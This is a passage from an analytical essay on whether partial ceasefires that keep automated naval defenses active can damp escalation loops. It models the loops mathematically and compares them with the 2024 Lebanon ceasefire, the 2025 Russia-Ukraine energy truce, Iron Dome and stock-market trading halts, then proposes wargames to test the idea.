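A group can limit these risks by choosing what to reveal. It should show that its attack weapons need time to become ready, but not how many interceptors it has left. It could report only which 20-kilometer square it is in, which is often enough to show which side of a line it is on. The other side would want to confirm the report, but the drone or satellite it used would also reveal the group's exact position. A neutral monitor could check instead and tell each side only whether the other is inside its agreed area, if both trusted the monitor not to leak.

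Timing matters even more. In the earlier model, each group's six boats carry 18 strike missiles, and the victim's defenses stop 12, or ten if the attack is a surprise. If both groups empty the launchers on three boats, each has nine missiles left, and even a surprise attack fails. If only one group empties them, its opponent can still disable one and a half of its boats, even with all its defenses ready. Its reply then drops from 13.5 missiles to fewer than seven, all of which the attacker can stop. The groups would therefore have to empty their launchers one boat at a time, each waiting for proof of the other's last step. At sea that could take days, and both crews would still need their defenses on until it was finished.

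## Does a partial pause calm a conflict?

Working defenses protect the crews during a pause, but the pause is meant to end the fighting. It can help do that by breaking the loop in which machines react to one another, giving people time to think, showing that a government doesn't want the fight, and stopping the damage that makes people want to retaliate. A partial halt does some of these better than others.

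### How a loop grows or dies out

Let *R* be the average number of hostile actions that each hostile action provokes. An action might be a missile launch or a boat turning to attack. If a crisis starts with ten actions, the *n*th round of replies contains 10*R*ⁿ of them. With *R* at 1.2, the tenth round has about 62 actions, and the two sides have taken about 320 in all. If each round takes ten seconds, all ten rounds take under two minutes.

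Suppose a halt on attacks cuts *R* to 0.3, because only machines that missed or disobeyed the order still reply. After a round of 10 actions, the next round has three, the one after that about one, and then there are almost none. The exchange ends after a total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 14 actions. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *R* for real weapons.

The loop dies out if *R* is below 1 and tends to grow if it is above 1. During a partial halt,

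*R* = *r* + *cn* + *mk*.

Here *r* is the number of replies from machines that failed to halt, which is 0.3. *c* is the share of actions that draw fire at the launcher, and *n* is the number of missiles in each such reply. *m* is the chance that an action leads the defenses to shoot down something harmless, and *k* is the number of attacks that this mistake provokes.

| What the halt allows | *R* | What follows ten actions |
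|---|---|---|
| Everything (no halt) | 1.2 | Grows to 62 in the tenth round |
| Interception only, without mistakes | 0.3 | Ends after about 14 actions |
| Also one missile at the launcher, after 40% of actions | 0.7 | Ends after about 33 actions |
| Also two missiles at the launcher, after 40% of actions | 1.1 | Grows to 26 in the tenth round |
| Interception only, with mistakes after 18% of actions that each provoke five attacks | 1.2 | Grows as if there were no halt |

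The 18% in the last row is the share of Patriot's engagements in Iraq in 2003 that were mistaken. Most defenses probably have a lower error rate, but a mistake that killed a patrol plane's crew could provoke more than five attacks.

These are averages, and chance matters a lot when there are few actions. If replies arrive independently at random (a Poisson distribution), an exchange started by one stray shot dies out by itself about 69% of the time, even when *R* is 1.2. With ten shots, that falls to about 2%. It is therefore much easier for a halt to end the exchange if it begins after the first shot than after the tenth.

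The loop can also die out when only one side halts. If one group replies to each action 0.3 times on average and the other 1.2 times, each full cycle multiplies the number of actions by 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36. Ten actions by the group that hasn't halted then lead to about 20 in total, including the first ten. This is encouraging for a navy that can't be sure its opponent received the order, but only if the opponent is reacting, because an opponent carrying out a plan will continue whether or not anyone replies.

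### Time, intent and damage

A captain whose defenses stay on can wait for better information with less risk to the crew. But some of the officers who should be finding out what happened will be busy watching radar and approving shots. People can also use the extra time badly. In their article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton point out that human investors deepened the 2010 flash crash by selling, and warn that people could likewise make an AI-driven escalation worse. The extra time is most useful if the two commanders can talk to each other.

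A partial halt is a weak signal of intent, and the absence of attacks is better evidence. Suppose an observer thinks the other group is equally likely to be restrained or hostile, and that a hostile group would have a 20% chance of attacking in any given hour. After ten quiet hours, the observer's confidence that the group is restrained should rise from 50% to about 90%. It should rise much less if a hostile group would wait for the best moment to attack.

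A partial halt can prevent more damage than a full one. Suppose the ten initial actions are missiles in flight and working defenses stop three out of four. Under a perfect full halt, nobody fires again, but the defenses are halted too, so all ten missiles can hit. Under the partial halt in the example, about 14 missiles are fired in total and about 3.6 hit. Fewer hits also give fewer people a reason to retaliate when the pause ends.

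### The Lebanon ceasefire of 2024

Much like a partial halt, the ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon that began on November 27, 2024 restricted offensive force but allowed self-defense. Lebanon's government agreed to prevent attacks on Israel by Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed group that had been fighting Israel since October 2023. Israel agreed not to carry out "any offensive military operations against Lebanese targets" by land, air or sea. Another clause preserved both countries' "inherent right of self-defense," according to the text published by Israel's military, the IDF.

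The text did not define self-defense. In a confidential letter that later leaked in part, the United States recognized Israel's right to respond to threats from southern Lebanon. It also recognized Israel's right to act elsewhere in the country against threats that were still developing, if Lebanon was unable or unwilling to stop them. Under that reading, bombing a rocket workshop could count as defense.

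The truce between Israel and Hezbollah seemed to work at first. The Lieber Institute's *The Suspension of Hostilities in the Israel-Hezbollah Armed Conflict* (2024) quotes the State Department's view that it had broadly succeeded "in stopping the fighting." According to the Meir Amit Center's *Spotlight on Terrorism* (2024), Hezbollah claimed at least 4,637 attacks between October 2023 and the truce, about 11 a day. OHCHR's *UN experts warn against continued violations of ceasefire in Lebanon* (2025) reports only four incidents of fire from Lebanon toward Israel between the start of the truce and October 2025, with no casualties. Deaths in Lebanon fell from an average of about 290 a month during the fighting to fewer than 30 a month in the year after the truce.

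Israel kept striking Lebanon after the ceasefire. The Alma Center, an Israeli research group, counted 669 airstrikes in the first year in *One Year Since the Ceasefire in Lebanon* (2025). Arab News reported in December 2025 that the conflict monitor ACLED had recorded 1,846 Israeli attacks, a figure that presumably includes shelling and other fire. UN peacekeepers recorded more than 1,000 projectiles or other trajectories crossing the border, nearly all from the Israeli side, according to UNIFIL's *One-year since the Cessation of Hostilities agreement* (2025). The UN human rights office verified that Israeli strikes had killed at least 127 civilians, according to Reuters' *Israeli strikes have killed at least 127 civilians in Lebanon since ceasefire* (2025).

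These figures allow a crude estimate of the loop. The Israeli military had reportedly confirmed more than 500 airstrikes by the time UN experts counted four incidents of fire from Lebanon, so fewer than one strike in 100 (about 0.8%) drew that kind of reply. Israel's strikes averaged 51 a month but rose to 84 in December 2024 and 80 in March 2025. The Alma Center attributes the two increases to three firing incidents in total, or about 20 extra strikes per incident. Multiplying 20 by 0.008 gives about 0.16 further strikes for each strike, far below 1, the level above which the exchange would grow.

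The ceasefire only partly explains that low number. The war had killed Hezbollah's leader and destroyed much of its arsenal, so the group may have held back because it was weak.

Breaking the loop also did little to stop strikes that were not replies. The Alma Center describes most of these as attacks on Hezbollah's efforts to rebuild, with targets including quarries and concrete factories. If one side launches 50 such strikes a month, cutting *R* to zero still leaves those 50.

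Surveillance helped sustain Israel's strikes in Lebanon. UNIFIL peacekeepers recorded more than 1,000 Israeli violations of Lebanese airspace in October 2025, the most since the fighting a year earlier. The Alma Center believes that some strikes hit targets revealed by new intelligence. A halted naval group that keeps its drones flying could likewise find new reasons to attack every day.

Israel presented the strikes as enforcement against a group that was rearming, and peacekeepers found more than 360 illegal weapons caches, although many may have predated the truce. Lebanese Prime Minister Nawaf Salam called the strikes "a one-sided war of attrition that is escalating" (Al-Monitor, 2025). Nohra and Daaboul (2025), in *The Israeli – Lebanese Ceasefire*, judged that the agreement had prevented an immediate return to large-scale war but had not produced lasting calm.

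The ceasefire ended on March 2, 2026, when Hezbollah fired missiles and drones at an Israeli missile defense site near Haifa. The United Nations' *Forty-third semi-annual report of the Secretary-General to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Hezbollah's reasons, including Israel's killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and "repeated Israeli aggressions." Hezbollah called its attacks "defensive," according to the Meir Amit Center's *Hezbollah's Use of Force During the Current Fighting Against Israel* (2026). Its leader, Naim Qassem, said Israel had not kept a single term in 15 months, according to Long War Journal's *Hezbollah leader vows to fight until the end* (2026). Israel's strikes during the ceasefire may have been a cause of the new war or mostly a justification for joining Iran's. By the end of March, the fighting had killed 1,268 people in Lebanon and displaced more than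 1.2 million.

The next truce, in April, gave Israel even more room by letting it act in self-defense "at any time, against planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks," according to the text in L'Orient Today. Naharnet's *State Dept. says Trump prohibition of Israeli attacks in Lebanon doesn't apply* (2026) reports that a drone strike killed at least one person in southern Lebanon only hours after the ceasefire began. An agreement on June 26 again kept both countries' right to self-defense and added that third parties could not invoke that right, which Just Security takes as a reference to Hezbollah and Iran. Hezbollah rejected the agreement.

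In late November 2026, the ceasefire was still nominally in effect. Israel said on November 26 that it had struck dozens of Hezbollah rockets and launchers at a training camp (Xinhua, *Israel strikes "dozens" Hezbollah rockets, launchers in S. Lebanon*, 2026). Four days later, Lebanese media reported more strikes in the south and drones over Beirut (Arab News, *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut*, 2026).

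For a weapon's designer, "planned" is the most dangerous word in the April text. An interceptor can fire only at an incoming missile, but software allowed to act against planned attacks could treat a boat loading its launchers as a target. Two groups following that rule would have permission to attack each other throughout the pause.

### The energy truce of 2025

In March 2025, Russia and Ukraine tried a different kind of partial halt, which protected only energy infrastructure. Vladimir Putin agreed in a call with Donald Trump on March 18 to stop striking it for 30 days, and Ukraine accepted the idea. Both countries could still shoot down missiles, but they could also still attack other targets.

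Russia and Ukraine disagreed about when the partial pause began. Russia counted from March 18 and Ukraine from March 25, after further talks with American officials. Between those dates, a gas metering station caught fire at Sudzha, in a part of Russia where Ukrainian troops had been fighting, and each side blamed the other. Accusations continued until Russia let the arrangement lapse in mid-April.

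Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, acknowledged in April that Russia was hitting energy sites less often, but said it was striking other civilian targets instead. On April 13, Russian ballistic missiles killed more than 30 people in the city of Sumy. The truce may have kept some power stations running, but there is little sign that it calmed the war. If a halt covers 30% of a force's targets and the force redirects those attacks to other targets, *R* does not change. A pause that protected destroyers but left the missile boats open to attack would probably fail for the same reason.

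### What months can show about minutes

Neither truce tests how a partial pause would work in a flash war. People ordered the strikes in Lebanon, usually with time to consider how Hezbollah might respond, and Hezbollah's leaders could decide to absorb hundreds of strikes without answering, whereas software with a fixed rule for replying might answer all of them. The estimate of 0.16 for Lebanon is therefore no guide to the value for two naval groups.

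A ten-minute pause would also avoid the dispute over rearming. Nobody can rebuild a rocket workshop in that time, so most of the reasons Israel gave for its strikes would not apply. But the dispute over what counts as an imminent attack would arise at once, so programmers would have to settle it beforehand. The Lebanon case is good evidence that a clause protecting "self-defense" doesn't settle it, because governments can accept the same words while meaning different things.

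The truces are more informative about what happens after the first hour, if governments extend an automatic pause. By then people are making the decisions again, and one side may have reasons to keep shooting that are unrelated to the original mistake.

### Iron Dome and the pressure to retaliate

Interception may calm a conflict even without a halt. If only hits provoke replies, defenses that stop three out of four missiles cut *R* from 1.2 to 0.3, as much as the halt on attacks did in the earlier example.

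Israel's Iron Dome offers some evidence that this happens between governments and armed groups. In the Gaza war that began in December 2008, before Iron Dome entered service, Israel sent in ground troops after about a week. In November 2012, Palestinian groups fired around 1,500 rockets in eight days, and Iron Dome intercepted more than 400. Six Israelis died. The government called up reservists for an invasion but accepted a ceasefire, and Israeli officials said the interceptors had given them time to make that choice.

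The war of 2014 suggests the opposite effect. Iron Dome again kept Israeli civilian deaths low, yet Israel invaded Gaza and the war lasted 50 days. It killed more than 2,100 Palestinians and over 70 people on the Israeli side, mostly soldiers. The Israeli public may have tolerated such a long campaign only because few rockets hit Israeli towns. This is plausible but hard to prove, because other factors could explain the difference from 2012. The invasion largely targeted tunnels, which Iron Dome can't stop, and in 2012 Egypt and the United States had pushed hard for a quick ceasefire.

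A larger attack in April 2024 better fits the view that defenses calm a conflict. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, mostly with systems other than Iron Dome. President Joe Biden urged Israel to treat the result as a victory, and Israel replied several days later with a limited strike. If the missiles had killed hundreds of people, Israel's government would have found it much harder to justify a limited strike at home.

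Good defenses reduce the pressure to retaliate or make peace immediately. This is nearly all benefit during a pause of minutes or hours, but over months a well-defended government may see little need to turn the pause into a settlement.

### When only part of a market stops

Stock exchanges have more experience with partial halts than navies do. On August 24, 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening, and automatic rules paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times while trading in others continued, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

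Many of the pauses hit exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks but represent a basket of other assets. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this reliably when trading in either is paused. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told a meeting that some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, Markets Media reported. The SEC (2017) later published a study it had commissioned on how the pauses affected linked options and futures.

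The comparison with weapons is loose because funds don't attack each other. But it gives designers a reason to check whether the functions that stay on depend on anything the halt turns off. For example, a pause that grounds all drones also shortens the reach of long-range interceptors. If a pause cuts every shared data link to block strikes, crews may lose track of friendly aircraft, as the Gettysburg's crew did.

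### Conditions for calm and a way to test them

A partial halt is most likely to calm a fight that neither government planned, because most of the shots are then replies. For this to work, automatic defenses must only intercept weapons already on their way and must not attack launchers. Mistakes also have to be rare. With *r* at 0.3 and no counter-fire, the loop dies out only if *mk* stays below 0.7. If shooting down one patrol plane would provoke 20 missiles, the defenses must make that mistake after less than 3.5% of hostile actions. People also need to take over within hours and be able to contact the other side, before either government finds its own reasons to resume striking.

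Navies could test much of this in a wargame. Two teams of officers would each command a simulated naval group like the one in the earlier example, with software controlling the boats at realistic speed. The organizers would randomly assign each game one of four defaults: no halt, a full halt, interception only, or interception with counter-fire. A stray missile would start the exchange in every game. In half the games, the defenses would also shoot down a harmless aircraft during the pause, and the teams would not know about this beforehand.

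The organizers would count how many attacks followed each attack, how many people died, and whether the teams resumed the war when the pause ended. They should also ask each team what it thought the other was doing, since a quiet pause may not last if both teams expect an attack. If fighting resumed in 30% of games under one default and 15% under another, the organizers would need about 120 games of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software could run thousands of preliminary games to find the most informative cases, and the officers could then play a few hundred games.

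A field test could then check the parts that a simulation is likely to get wrong. Two squadrons of uncrewed boats from different suppliers could meet at sea with launchers that send radio messages instead of firing missiles. Testers would jam some of the halt orders and fly real aircraft and drones nearby. They would use the boats' logs to count how often a defensive shot led the other squadron's software to attack, which would give navies their first measured value of *R*.
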